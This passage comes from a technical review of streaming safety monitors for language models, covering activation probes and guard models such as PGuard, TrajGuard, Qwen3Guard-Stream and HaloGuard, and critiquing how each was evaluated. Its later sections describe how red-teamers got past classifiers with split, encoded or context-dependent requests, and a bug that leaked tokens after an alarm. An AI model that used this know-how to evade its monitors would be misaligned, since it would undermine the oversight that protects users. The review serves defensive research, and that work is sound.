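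They also tried using the highest score so far as the prediction, which seems natural because one alarm is enough to stop a response. This did worse than the softmax weights, perhaps because each training step then adjusts only the highest-scoring position. Phasing in the maximum gradually during training also did worse.

The probe beat an extra-small text classifier and almost matched a small one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. That is impressive for a weighted sum, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did. The 1.4% figure is also somewhat optimistic, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge, because an attack counted as blocked even if the flag came after the model had written something dangerous.

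### Do probes and text classifiers make different mistakes?

A second monitor adds little if it misses the same responses as the first. Cunningham and colleagues compared how their monitors ranked the attempted jailbreaks from least to most suspicious. The rankings from the probe and the small text classifier were less similar than those from the two text classifiers, even though all three monitors were trained on the same kind of data.

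They then combined pairs of monitors by averaging their logits:

$$z = \alpha z_1 + (1-\alpha) z_2.$$

The probe and the small text classifier together let through fewer attacks than either did alone. This combination also beat the pair of text classifiers, which takes more compute to run. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weighting $\alpha$ on the test set, which normally makes a result look better than it is, but equal weights worked nearly as well for the probe and small classifier.

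This is good evidence that the probe adds information, but it doesn't show which cases each monitor catches. A breakdown by topic or type of jailbreak would be more useful to someone deciding whether to run both. In Anthropic's production design, the probe screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a text classifier, and the final decision uses both scores.

### Technical vocabulary and false alarms

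He and colleagues, who include two of the lead researchers on *Constitutional Classifiers++*, examine why the probe flags harmless science. They argue that the softmax weights make training depend on a few high-scoring positions in the text. In biology or chemistry, those positions may contain technical terms that appear in both legitimate work and weapons research. The original training data already included many harmless technical exchanges, so adding more might not solve the problem.

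Their alternative averages the $K$ highest windows, with $K = 8$, and applies the loss to that average:

$$z_{\text{seq}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}_K} \bar z_t,$$

where $\mathcal{T}_K$ contains the positions of those windows. A second term penalises uneven scores across the suspicious parts of harmless exchanges. They leave this term out for harmful exchanges, which may have a dangerous request in one place and the details much further on.

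On tests about biological weapons, He and colleagues report a 35.55% improvement over strong streaming probes in the share of harmful exchanges caught at a 1% false-positive rate. The gain was much smaller on general high-stakes conversations, where the method sometimes did slightly worse than the best older probe. They suggest that these conversations were too short, at about 300 tokens compared with 3,000 for the CBRN exchanges, and that their labels followed looser definitions.

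The probe can still react strongly to a single word despite the eight-window requirement, because neighbouring windows overlap. One extreme token appears in 16 windows and can raise all eight of the highest scores. The measured gains suggest that the requirement helps anyway.

Most probes read the *residual stream*, the running total to which each layer adds its output. He and colleagues also got better results by probing the separate outputs of each layer's attention and feed-forward parts, before the model adds them to the total.

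### PGuard: probes with a memory

A moving average reflects only how high the recent scores were. The probe in *PGuard* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) retains more information about the answer so far, because some harm may depend on how the parts of an answer fit together. The team at Alibaba built the monitor for the company's Qwen models and left the models themselves unchanged.

PGuard reads three layers, chosen separately for each model, and mixes their states with weights that it recomputes at every token. It then uses one of three designs:

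- The stateless version classifies the mixed state at the current token and remembers nothing.
- The recurrent version uses a *gated recurrent unit* (GRU), a small network with a memory vector $c_t$ that it updates at each token.
- The attention version keeps several moving averages of the hidden states, some covering recent tokens and others reaching further back. An attention step compares the current state with these averages and decides how much to use each one.

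The GRU's update is

$$c_t = (1-u_t)\odot c_{t-1} + u_t \odot \hat c_t,$$

where $\hat c_t$ is a proposed new memory, $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry, and $u_t$ contains learned values between 0 and 1 that decide how much of the old memory to replace. The initial memory $c_0$ is a summary of the prompt.

Lin and colleagues also divide each training example into segments and label each segment, rather than giving the whole exchange one label. They apply the loss at positions near the end of each segment. This takes more annotation, but it gives the probe the approximate location of the harm during training.

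The table compares the versions for Qwen3-8B with three guard models of the same size. The F1 score is an average over eight sets of responses. The sensitive responses are harmless answers from XSTest and OR-Bench, which both test over-refusal. The everyday ones come from general instructions and WildChat.

| Monitor | F1 on responses | Sensitive harmless responses flagged | Everyday harmless responses flagged |
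|---|---|---|---|
| PGuard, stateless | 0.815 | 7.1% | 2.8% |
| PGuard, GRU | 0.845 | 4.5% | 2.4% |
| PGuard, attention | 0.858 | 4.5% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 0.830 | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 0.866 | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.881 | 1.0% | 2.2% |

Memory clearly helps on responses. On Qwen3.5-9B, the GRU had an F1 of 0.860, compared with 0.833 for attention and 0.795 for the stateless version. But on prompts about cyberattacks and CBRN weapons, the stateless version scored highest on the same model.

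PGuard's F1 scores are about as good as a separate guard's, but its attention version wrongly flagged about ten times as many sensitive but harmless responses as Qwen3Guard-Stream, which also judges responses as they appear.

The versions with memory also gave steadier scores. About 93% of the samples that the attention version flagged scored above 0.5 for at least 50 tokens in a row, compared with 60% to 69% for the stateless version. Steady scores make it easier to set a stopping rule, but they can still be wrong.

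Of the harmful responses that PGuard detected, it flagged 86.3% within the first tenth of the text. This figure excludes the responses that PGuard missed, and Lin and colleagues don't compare the alarms with the point where harm began. Since the states contain information about the prompt, the request may have triggered many of the early alarms.

Counting arithmetic operations understates how much PGuard slows generation. The probe's calculations are tiny, but each one requires the graphics processor to start a small job, and sending scores back to the main program can make the language model wait. Before optimisation, the attention version reduced output speed by 4.6% to 5.3%. Lin and colleagues then merged small operations, sent scores in the background and computed them only every few tokens, while still updating the memory at every token. After these changes, output speed fell by at most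 1.7% with the stateless version, 2.3% with attention and 2.9% with the GRU. By their measurements, serving a second large guard model can raise total resource use to as much as 2.7 times that of the main model alone.

Sending PGuard's alarms to YuFeng-XGuard for a second check raised F1 from 95.2% to 96.7% on a set of jailbreaks, entirely by reducing false alarms. The reported percentages are consistent with a test containing as few as 62 harmful items, in which case the second check removed only two false alarms.

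*TRACE* (2026) also uses a GRU but trains it with one label per response. At each token, the network estimates the chance $r_i$ that the response becomes harmful there, and combines these estimates into a cumulative risk:

$$R_t = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{t}(1-r_i).$$

The cumulative risk can only rise, which suits a monitor that stops a response permanently. But small errors add up in long answers. A harmless response with an estimate of 0.001 at every token reaches a cumulative risk of 63% after 1,000 tokens. *TRACE* also acknowledges that crossing the threshold doesn't show where the harm starts, because the training labels don't mark that point.

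### TrajGuard: following the drift of the states

The probes described so far are all classifiers trained on labelled exchanges. *TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead measures whether the hidden states move towards a region associated with harmful requests.

They collected states from 8,000 harmless and 10,000 malicious instructions and computed the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of each group. The covariance describes how widely the states spread in each direction. A new state $h$ then has a distance from each group,

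$$d_C(h) = (h-\mu_C)^\top \Sigma_C^{-1}(h-\mu_C),$$

which counts a deviation more heavily in directions where the group varies little. The risk at token $t$ is

$$r_t = d_{\text{harmless}}(h_t) - d_{\text{harmful}}(h_t),$$

so it is positive when the state is closer to the malicious group. Liu and colleagues call the method training-free. It does avoid the usual gradient training, but it still fits a statistical classifier to 18,000 labelled examples.

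In jailbroken responses, the states at the end of the prompt often overlapped with those of harmless requests, then drifted towards the malicious region as the model wrote. Llama-2-7B took more than 37 tokens on average to cross the threshold, while Vicuna-7B crossed it almost immediately. This fits Doda's finding that a disguised request can go undetected at the last prompt token, and is a good reason to keep monitoring after the prompt.

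The complete system works as follows:

1. At each token, it computes the risk in eight layers and smooths each layer's values over the last eight tokens, ignoring extremes.
2. It averages the layers and updates a moving average of the result.
3. If this average stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, the system pauses the response and asks the language model whether the conversation so far is unsafe.
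4. If the verdict is "unsafe", the system ends the response. Otherwise it resets the risk and continues.

Liu and colleagues tested this with 100 harmful requests and twelve kinds of jailbreak. The table shows the average share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No defence | Llama Guard 3 | Qwen3Guard | TrajGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52% | 20% | 7% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 21% | 8% | 4% |
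| Mistral-7B | 75% | 26% | 9% | 10% |
| Vicuna-7B | 75% | 24% | 8% | 5% |

These are strong results, but the two guard models read only the prompts, while TrajGuard also had the response. Letting the guards read the response would have been a fairer test. An attack counted as successful only if GPT-4o gave the response the highest harm score, so partly harmful answers don't appear in the table.

Encoded requests were the hardest for TrajGuard. Llama Guard stopped none of them, while TrajGuard reduced their average success rate from 29% to 14%. Liu and colleagues reason that the model has to decode a request internally before it can answer, which exposes the meaning in its hidden states. The remaining 14% suggests that this exposure is often too weak to show up in the distances, or that the judging step clears some of the flagged responses.

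TrajGuard needs its judging step to avoid false alarms. On Vicuna, removing that step raised the false-positive rate on harmless questions from about 1% to 18.4%. Distance from a group of malicious prompts is evidently a crude measure of harm, so TrajGuard works more like a cascade than a standalone probe. It called the judge for about 6% of ordinary instructions but nearly half of XSTest's harmless questions.

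Nearly all the delay comes from the judge as well. For responses of up to 128 tokens, the distance calculations added 0.8 milliseconds per response and the full system added 190 milliseconds. Calling the judge every 40 tokens without the distance check added 750 milliseconds. Liu and colleagues report a main overhead figure of 5.2 milliseconds per token, several times what 190 milliseconds would imply for a 128-token response. The delay probably depends heavily on how often the test questions trigger the judge.

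TrajGuard intervened after an average of 18 to 33 tokens for most types of jailbreak, and after about 86 for the slowest type. To keep users from seeing text generated before the intervention, an operator would have to hold back at least that many tokens.

### Speculative Probing: reusing the draft module

Every probe that reads one token's state relies on that state to summarise the text well enough. Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026) argue in *Speculative Probing* that it often doesn't, and that many services already run a component that could do better.

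That component comes from *speculative decoding*, a way to speed up generation. A small draft module guesses the next few tokens, and the main model checks all the guesses in one pass. In models such as Qwen3.5, the draft module is a single transformer layer trained together with the main model. It takes the main model's final hidden states as input and keeps its own cache of keys and values for the whole text.

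Speculative Probing gives this layer one extra position. Where the layer would normally receive the vector for the next token, it receives a learned vector $e_1$ instead:

$$a_1 = \mathrm{Draft}(h_n, e_1), \qquad s = \sigma(w^\top a_1).$$

Here $h_n$ is the main model's state at the latest token. While computing $a_1$, the draft layer can attend to every earlier position through its cache, so it can use evidence from anywhere in the text. Only $e_1$ and $w$ need training, about 8,200 parameters for Qwen3.5-9B. A longer version runs the layer up to five times, each time with a new learned vector. The system discards the extra positions afterwards, so generation continues as before.

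To show the weakness of relying on a single summary of a document, Zhang and colleagues hid personal information in half of a set of 2,048-token documents. A conventional probe classified 72% of the documents correctly, while Speculative Probing and Google's MultiMax both classified all 100 test documents correctly. Zhang and colleagues call the conventional probe a last-token probe but describe its input as an average over the document's states, so the experiment mainly shows that averaging obscures a short passage, as Kramár and colleagues also found.

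The main experiments use the last token. The table gives accuracy in percent for two models. Speculative Probing uses one learned vector here. Each task's examples are split evenly between two classes, so guessing would score 50%.

| Task | Model | Last-token probe | MultiMax | Speculative Probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User contradicts the system's instructions | Qwen3.5-9B | 80.2 | 92.9 | 90.1 |
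| | MiniCPM4.1-8B | 65.0 | 76.8 | 77.4 |
| Reasoning goes in circles | Qwen3.5-9B | 89.5 | 87.5 | 91.5 |
| | MiniCPM4.1-8B | 83.5 | 82.5 | 86.0 |
| Reasoning explores several approaches | Qwen3.5-9B | 76.5 | 87.0 | 84.5 |
| | MiniCPM4.1-8B | 68.0 | 78.5 | 66.5 |
| Prompt is unsafe | Qwen3.5-9B | 74.1 | 80.5 | 76.2 |
| | MiniCPM4.1-8B | 65.2 | 67.0 | 65.8 |

The last-token probe did much worse on two of the tasks, but was competitive at detecting circular reasoning and not far behind on unsafe prompts, most of which had fewer than 50 tokens. So its weakness seems real but depends on the task. The comparison is also confounded because the last-token probe reads the final layer and MultiMax reads a middle one, so a last-token probe on a middle layer might close part of the gap.

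The argument is also weaker against a probe that runs throughout a response. Cunningham and colleagues' probe reads the states at every token, one token at a time. A high score at any token can stop the response, so the final state doesn't need to contain information about a dangerous sentence from 500 tokens earlier.

The safety task is to classify prompts, so it provides no evidence about harmful responses. On that task, Speculative Probing with Qwen3.5-9B did slightly better than Qwen3Guard, which scored 74.5%, and much better than Llama Guard 3, which scored 67.3%. With MiniCPM4.1-8B, it did worse than both guards. Unlike the guards, the probes also had the advantage of training on 10,000 prompts from the same dataset. Results on a different dataset, WildGuardMix, are more encouraging. A version for Qwen3.5-9B with two learned vectors, trained only on the first dataset, scored 79.0% there,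 while MultiMax and the last-token probe both fell to 69.0%.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that each additional task adds under 1% overhead, but they derive this from operation counts and don't report measured delays. Judging by PGuard, the real overhead could be higher.

The compute comparison between Speculative Probing and MultiMax also assumes a single verdict on a complete text. During streaming, MultiMax can keep its highest scores so far and process only the new token, which takes about 400,000 multiplications for a model with 4,096 numbers per state. Speculative Probing must rerun the draft layer for each new verdict, which takes at least 17 million. MultiMax would therefore use less compute for a check after every token. Speculative Probing makes more sense for occasional checks, or for running several classifiers on the same text.

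### Access, retraining and what the model represents

All of these monitors need the generating model's internal states, which customers using a remote service usually can't read. Speculative Probing also needs a good draft module. Its results were mostly worse on MiniCPM4.1, whose draft module came from a separate, much smaller training run, though differences between the main models may partly explain this.

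A probe's weights apply to only one model's activations, whereas a text guard can protect many models. Lin and colleagues had to select layers and train PGuard again for each new model, even within the Qwen family. They also recalibrated its separate thresholds for 29 categories of harm. TrajGuard needs new reference groups for specialised fields such as medicine or law, and Speculative Probing needs thousands of labelled examples for each task. Smaller changes to a model may not require a new probe, since the probes from He and colleagues still worked after the cipher fine-tuning.

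A probe also depends on what the model represents. If the model doesn't represent a combination of steps as dangerous, the probe may have nothing to detect, while a more knowledgeable text guard could still flag the danger. PGuard's results on such material vary widely between models. On hazardous biology questions from the WMDP benchmark, the stateless version had an F1 of 0.07 with Qwen3-8B and 0.55 with Qwen3.5-9B. A larger model doesn't guarantee better results. Across all the cyber and CBRN tests, the same version scored 0.83 with the 9-billion-parameter model and 0.77 with a 122-billion-parameter model.

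Lin and colleagues suspect that long role-play and fictional framing may also leave too weak a signal, but they tested PGuard only on fixed collections of jailbreaks. Attackers who adapt to a probe can weaken it further. Liu and colleagues describe this problem as unsolved for monitors based on hidden states.

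## Separate guard models that read the response as it streams

An operator who can't read the generating model's hidden states can still run a second language model over its text. This guard model computes its own hidden states for the prompt and the response so far, and a small classifier turns the newest state into a score. Developers can fine-tune all of the guard model's layers for the task, while a probe can only use the states the generating model computes.

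A streaming guard keeps its own KV cache, so it reads each token only once. Guards built for finished responses usually reread the text from the beginning at every check. The Qwen Team (2025), in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, simulated this by resubmitting the response so far to such a guard after every 32 new tokens. That guard's running time grew much faster with response length than the streaming version's. For a 1,024-token response, the 32 checks would process 16,896 response tokens, more than 16 times the response's length.

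As with probes, training is the harder problem, because the guard has to score every prefix but most datasets have only one label per response.

### Giving every prefix the final label

The simplest solution is to give every prefix the label of the finished response. Anthropic's researchers did this for the output classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers*, which they trained to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{next}} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{BCE}(y, p_t).$$

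$y$ is the label of the full response, and $p_t$ is the predicted probability of harm after $t$ tokens. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{next}}$, weighted by $\lambda$, is the ordinary next-token prediction loss, which helps keep the classifier from overfitting.

As with a probe trained this way, the result is a forecaster, so an innocent opening can get a high score if it often leads to harm. (A guard called StreamGuard also forecasts harm.)

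Stopping a response can't be undone, so over the first three quarters of training, the researchers gradually replaced $p_t$ with the highest score so far. This improved the classifier but didn't work as well for the later probe from Cunningham and colleagues.

### FineHarm and the Streaming Content Monitor

In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) labelled individual words instead. Their dataset, FineHarm, contains about 29,000 prompt-response pairs. They had a language model label every sentence as harmful or harmless, and dropped responses whose sentence labels contradicted the response label. In each harmful sentence, they labelled content words such as nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful, and function words such as prepositions as harmless.

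This is crude, because in a sentence about stealing a neighbour's car, "neighbour" and "car" would both count as harmful. Li and colleagues settled on it after trying two alternatives, checking the results by hand, and finding neither good enough. One alternative compared the probabilities that a safety-trained model and its uncensored version gave to each word, and the other asked a strong model to pick out the harmful words.

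Their guard, the Streaming Content Monitor, is a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. During training it has one classifier that scores each token and another that scores the whole response from its last token. A third part of the loss ties the two together:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{logic}} = -\log\big(1 - c_{\text{resp}} + c_{\text{resp}} \cdot \max_i c_i\big),$$

where $c_{\text{resp}}$ is the score for the response and $c_i$ the score for token $i$. If the response scores 0.9 but no token scores above 0.2, this loss is 1.27. If one token scores 0.95, the loss falls to 0.05, so training pushes the guard to find at least one harmful token in every response that it considers harmful.

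Li and colleagues also want harmless responses to contain no harmful tokens, but this formula does little to enforce that. With a response score of 0.1 and a token score of 0.9, the loss is 0.01, so the constraint has to come from the ordinary token labels. Removing this loss term still lowered the results by 0.9 to 5.4 points.

After training, the system discards the response classifier and stops the response once $k$ tokens have scored as harmful. Raising $k$ increased precision from about 84% to 98% and reduced recall from about 99% to 91%. Li and colleagues used validation data to choose a value of $k$ from 1 to 10.

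The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless responses, in percent. The middle column gives the scores of a classifier trained on finished responses but applied to every prefix.

| Size of guard | Ordinary classifier, finished response | Ordinary classifier, every prefix | Streaming Content Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 95.7 | 88.8 | 95.6 |
| 1.5 billion | 98.2 | 87.8 | 97.9 |
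| 7 billion | 92.8 | 78.6 | 97.5 |

The monitor needed only 18% of a harmful response's tokens on average, and it caught about half of these responses within the first tenth.

The largest ordinary classifier did worst on prefixes, probably because it was judging little more than the prompt when it read unfinished responses. Li and colleagues don't test for this, but FineHarm's composition suggests it. Of the 18,768 responses to harmful prompts, 12,677 are harmful, compared with only 160 of the 10,314 responses to harmless prompts. A rule that flagged every response to a harmful prompt, and nothing else, would have a macro-F1 of 78.3% on the whole dataset. Its precision and recall for both classes would also be within one point of the 7-billion-parameter classifier's.

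The Streaming Content Monitor must be using the response, because it couldn't reach 97.5% from the prompt alone. But that result comes from FineHarm's test split, which has the same sources and labelling method as the training data. *NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the largest version on three other datasets, where its F1 for harmful responses averaged 74.5%.

### Qwen3Guard-Stream: continuing the response to find where harm begins

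The Qwen Team worked out token labels by asking how each prefix was likely to continue. For every unsafe training response, they proceeded as follows:

1. They cut the response after each token and had several language models complete it.
2. Qwen3Guard-Gen, their guard for finished responses, classified the completions. A prefix became a candidate if at least 85% of its completions were unsafe or "controversial", a label for content whose harmfulness depends on context or policy.
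3. A much larger model then read each candidate prefix and judged whether it was already unsafe, without guessing what came next.
4. The first token to pass both tests marked the start of the harm. That token and all later ones received the response's label, and earlier tokens counted as safe.

The second step estimates $q_t$, the probability of harm, for a mixture of models rather than for the model that wrote the response. The third step is necessary because $q_t$ can be high even when the text so far is harmless, since some models will continue a harmless paragraph with harmful text.

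The finished guard has two classification heads on one underlying model. The prompt head gives one verdict at the end of the user's message, so it can serve as a prompt-time gate. The response head scores every response token, and the system raises an alarm only when it labels two consecutive tokens unsafe or controversial. Operators can run the guard in strict mode, which treats controversial content as unsafe, or in loose mode, which treats it as safe.

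Streaming lowered F1 by about two points compared with Qwen3Guard-Gen, which sees the whole response. Human annotators marked the first unsafe or controversial sentence in 813 responses, and the streaming guard's first alarm fell in that sentence nearly 86% of the time. The Qwen Team had dropped the responses on which annotators disagreed, so these are the clearer cases. On 569 responses that included a model's chain of thought, the guard caught only about 67% within 128 tokens. The team attributes this to the loose structure of such reasoning.

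### NExT-Guard: streaming without token labels

Fang and colleagues argue that token labels are unnecessary. A guard for finished responses still reads them from left to right, so its hidden states should contain evidence of harm well before the end. NExT-Guard extracts this evidence with a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that converts a hidden state into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each number, called a feature, tends to correspond to one recognisable concept.

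To find the features that matter, Fang and colleagues ran safe and unsafe exchanges through Qwen3Guard-Gen and recorded each feature's highest value in each exchange. They then gave feature $j$ the score

$$s_j = \frac{m_j - m'_j}{d_j + d'_j},$$

where $m_j$ and $d_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of those values in unsafe exchanges, and $m'_j$ and $d'_j$ are the same quantities in safe ones. A feature scores highly if it is consistently stronger in unsafe exchanges. The system keeps about 32 of the best features, adds up their values at each new token with the scores as weights, and stops the response when the total exceeds a threshold. This requires only one label per exchange.

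Fang and colleagues call the method training-free and say it can use autoencoders that other researchers have published. But they also describe training an autoencoder on Qwen3Guard-Gen for their experiments, so the method isn't always training-free. The choice of layer also affects F1, which rose by about 20 points when they moved from layer 9 to layer 18.

The table shows their F1 scores for harmful responses, in percent.

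| Guard | SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | Aegis 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming Content Monitor, 7B | 59.8 | 83.4 | 80.4 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 4B | 63.7 | 84.6 | 82.7 | 77.0 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, 8B (finished responses) | 63.2 | 84.8 | 85.1 | 77.7 |
| NExT-Guard | 88.8 | 81.2 | 82.9 | 84.3 |

NExT-Guard's lead comes entirely from SafeRLHF. On the other two datasets, it averages 82.1%, while Qwen3Guard-Stream averages 83.7%. The Qwen3Guard figures are close to those the Qwen Team reports for loose mode. In strict mode, the 4-billion-parameter streaming guard scored 67.6% on SafeRLHF in the team's own tests. NExT-Guard therefore seems roughly as good as guards trained on token labels, which makes it useful when token labels are too expensive to collect.

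NExT-Guard's alarms may be better timed. Fang and colleagues had people mark the first unsafe token in 300 responses where the harm was easy to locate. NExT-Guard's alarms followed roughly the same distribution as the human marks, while Qwen3Guard-Stream and the Streaming Content Monitor often raised theirs earlier. This seems to conflict with the Qwen Team's 86% figure. The two evaluations used different responses, which may explain some of the discrepancy. An alarm can also fall in the right sentence but before the first unsafe word, though that wouldn't explain alarms near the beginning of a response. Fang and colleagues attribute the early alarms to overreaction to individual keywords.

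### HaloGuard 2.0 and the prompt shortcut

A guard can also flag a response early because it has judged the prompt. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026) tests for this directly. Its guard is a version of Qwen3.5 with 0.8 billion parameters and a linear head that scores every response token. The guard reads a short safety policy, the prompt and the response so far.

They define the *onset* as the first character of the earliest passage that makes a response unsafe. Tokens before the onset are treated as safe, and all tokens from it onwards as unsafe. If a response opens with a refusal but then gives harmful instructions, the onset is where the instructions begin. In responses that start out safe, tokens within 16 positions of the onset get three to five times as much weight in training, so that the guard learns when to flag the response.

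But in their first training set of 478,532 responses, 97.8% of the unsafe ones were harmful from the first token, because the models that wrote them started complying immediately. A guard trained on such data can do well without using much of the answer.

Lenin and colleagues built 332 matched pairs of responses to test their guard model. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, but one turns harmful partway through and the other never does. The guard flagged only the harmful response in 13.9% of pairs, both responses in 45.8%, and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the safe one, though a guard that was reading the responses badly should have done so at least a few times. On the harmful responses, its first alarm came a median of 40 tokens before the harmful content began.

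This is strong evidence that the guard was mostly judging the prompt, and it makes very early detection, such as PGuard's, look less impressive.

Several attempts to fix the problem failed. Relabelling 19,033 borderline responses as safe, without adding similar unsafe ones, halved the false-positive rate but lowered recall by 17 points, because the guard started treating whole topics as safe. An early set of matched pairs raised pair accuracy from 13.9% to 88%, but average F1 on six benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points. The safe and unsafe responses in those pairs came from different models, so the guard may have learned to recognise each model's writing style.

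The final corrective set has 106,043 responses. Every safe response has an unsafe counterpart from the same model, with similar vocabulary and length. In about half of the unsafe responses, the harm starts after a safe opening. The developers generated the opening and the harmful continuation separately, so they know exactly where the harm begins.

Fine-tuning the guard on this set alone lowered its benchmark score, so Lenin and colleagues averaged the weights of the original and corrected guards:

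$$\theta_{\text{released}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\theta_{\text{original}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\theta_{\text{corrected}}.$$

This raised the average F1 from 72.8% to 83.6% and cut false alarms by 38%. The best version of Qwen3Guard-Stream scored 81.0%, and Qwen3Guard-Gen scored 83.6% with at least five times as many parameters.

Averaging undid part of the correction, though. In an earlier round of training, an averaged guard caught 47.6% of the harmful turns in the matched pairs, while the corrected guard alone caught 72.6%. Lenin and colleagues don't give a pair accuracy for the released guard, but it probably still misses many harmful responses that start out harmless. They suggest giving the corrected guard more weight if early detection matters more than the overall score.

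The benchmark comparison also favours HaloGuard. Its developers wrote the corrective data partly from the guard's errors on the same six benchmarks. They removed exact copies and near-duplicates of benchmark items, but the guard was still trained on the kinds of cases it had failed. They also tuned the alarm thresholds on the benchmarks. Tuning on one half of each benchmark and testing on the other gave 83.3%, but this split corrects only for the threshold tuning.

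SafeRLHF shows how much this could matter. About 55% of its responses are unsafe, so flagging everything would give an F1 of 71%, higher than any of the 17 competing guards scored. Those guards apparently separate safe from unsafe differently than the dataset's labels do. HaloGuard scored 81.7% after training on cases modelled on benchmark errors, and NExT-Guard chose its features using samples from public benchmarks, which may have included SafeRLHF. Both may have learned SafeRLHF's labelling policy more than a better way to detect harm.

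Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 benchmark errors from an intermediate version of HaloGuard and attributed 19.4% to wrong labels and 18.1% to policy disagreements. A difference of one or two percentage points between guards therefore means little, but a few of HaloGuard's weaknesses are larger. It missed 30.1% of the harmful responses in WildGuardTest, and a separate version for 17 languages missed 22.2% of harmful responses in Hindi, compared with 4.6% in English.

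HaloGuard raises an alarm if one token scores at least 0.975 or two consecutive tokens each score at least 0.70. The first condition lets it catch a harmful answer of a single token, which a rule requiring a long run of high scores would always miss. Such answers are rare in benchmarks, so missing them has little effect on average benchmark scores.

Lenin and colleagues report that the guard takes 0.37 milliseconds per token when it scores 64 responses at once on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor. That figure is the 23.7 milliseconds needed to score one new token in all 64 responses, divided by 64. It is a fair measure of the compute used per token, but each response still waits the full 23.7 milliseconds for its score. A model that writes more than about 42 tokens per second in each response would get ahead of the guard.

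### Harm that appears only alongside the prompt

A guard that never sees the prompt can't use it as a shortcut, but it can miss responses that are harmful only in light of the prompt. The 2025 system in *Constitutional Classifiers* had this limitation because its output classifier read only the response. To compensate, the developers trained the input classifier to block prompts designed to make the answer unintelligible on its own.

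The developers tested the two classifiers on a sample of prompts from their *red-teaming* programme, in which they paid people to look for jailbreaks. With only the model's own safety training, about 14% of these prompts succeeded. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. However, this version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product. An improved version, designed to block content about chemical weapons, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

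The programme also exposed a software error outside the classifiers that let users receive up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had raised an alarm.

Cunningham and colleagues later found that some attacks got past both classifiers. They spread out the request so that the prompt looked harmless, and the answer was hard to recognise as harmful, in some cases unless it was read with the prompt. These attacks usually make the model less capable. On difficult science questions, two of them cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. The wide range worried Cunningham and colleagues, because attackers could probably find methods that weaken the model less.

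A single exchange classifier replaced the two classifiers. It first checks the prompt alone, then checks the response together with the prompt, in small batches of tokens as the model writes. Caching the prompt limits the computation needed for the repeated checks. The exchange classifier needed no special training because the standard input classifier already worked well on prompts and responses together.

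Red-teamers then tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted a jailbreak as a high-risk vulnerability if, for more than five of the questions, it got at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| | Separate input and output classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Protected model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 |
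| Model that reads the response | Smaller than Claude Haiku 3.5 | Claude Haiku 3.5 |
| Red-team queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Compute, relative to the older system | 100% | 150% |
| Refusals on production traffic | 0.073% | 0.038% |

The exchange classifier had less than half the rate of vulnerabilities, but the counts are too small to be strong evidence that it is more robust. If the two systems were equally robust and each query were equally likely to reveal a vulnerability, there would be about a one in four chance of finding two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier. The time attackers needed is somewhat better evidence. Four jailbreaks got answers to all eight questions from the older system, and they took an average of 27 hours to find, by the red-teamers' own estimates.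 Only one jailbreak did so on the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours.

The two systems also protected different models. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this matters much, because earlier results suggested that robustness depends mostly on the classifiers. The difference in classifier size is a more serious complication. The exchange classifier used a larger model to read the response, which is also why it needed 50% more compute. Some of the improvement may come from the larger model rather than from seeing the prompt. To separate the two effects, they would have to test an equally large classifier with the prompt hidden.

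There is still good reason to show the guard the prompt, because training can't recover information that is missing from the guard's input. Compute is also less of an obstacle than it was, since a later cascade needed far less of it. But the experiment doesn't show whether the exchange classifier had learned to judge the prompt instead of the response. Its low refusal rate is only weak evidence against this, because ordinary traffic contains few dangerous-sounding prompts with safe answers. Matched pairs like HaloGuard's would be a better test.

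## Forecasting a harmful response before the harm is written

Suppose a response to the Wi-Fi question begins "To join a secured network, you first need to". Nothing in it is harmful yet, though there may be good reason to expect harm soon. The score a monitor should give these words depends on what its developers trained it to predict.

### Three prediction targets

A monitor can predict three different things from a response prefix $y_{\le t}$:

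- *Harm already in the text.* The correct answer for the Wi-Fi opening is 0, because it contains no harmful content. Qwen3Guard-Stream learned this target from labels that mark where harm begins.
- *Harm in the finished response.* The correct answer is the final label $z$, which is 1 if this particular response later gave the steps and 0 if it didn't.
- *Expected harm over the possible continuations.* If the model would go on to give the steps in 7 out of 10 continuations, the correct answer is 0.7. This is the probability $q_t$ from the information argument.

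A monitor trained with the final label on every prefix, like Anthropic's first output classifier, also learns to estimate $q_t$, but from noisier labels than one trained on the average label over 16 independent continuations. That average has only a sixteenth of the variance of a single final label.

A monitor that forecasts harm instead of detecting it can act before the user sees anything harmful, but it will also stop responses that would have stayed safe. Even if its forecasts are perfectly calibrated, three in ten of the responses it stops at a forecast of 0.7 would have been harmless.

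### How a forecast can succeed without reading the response

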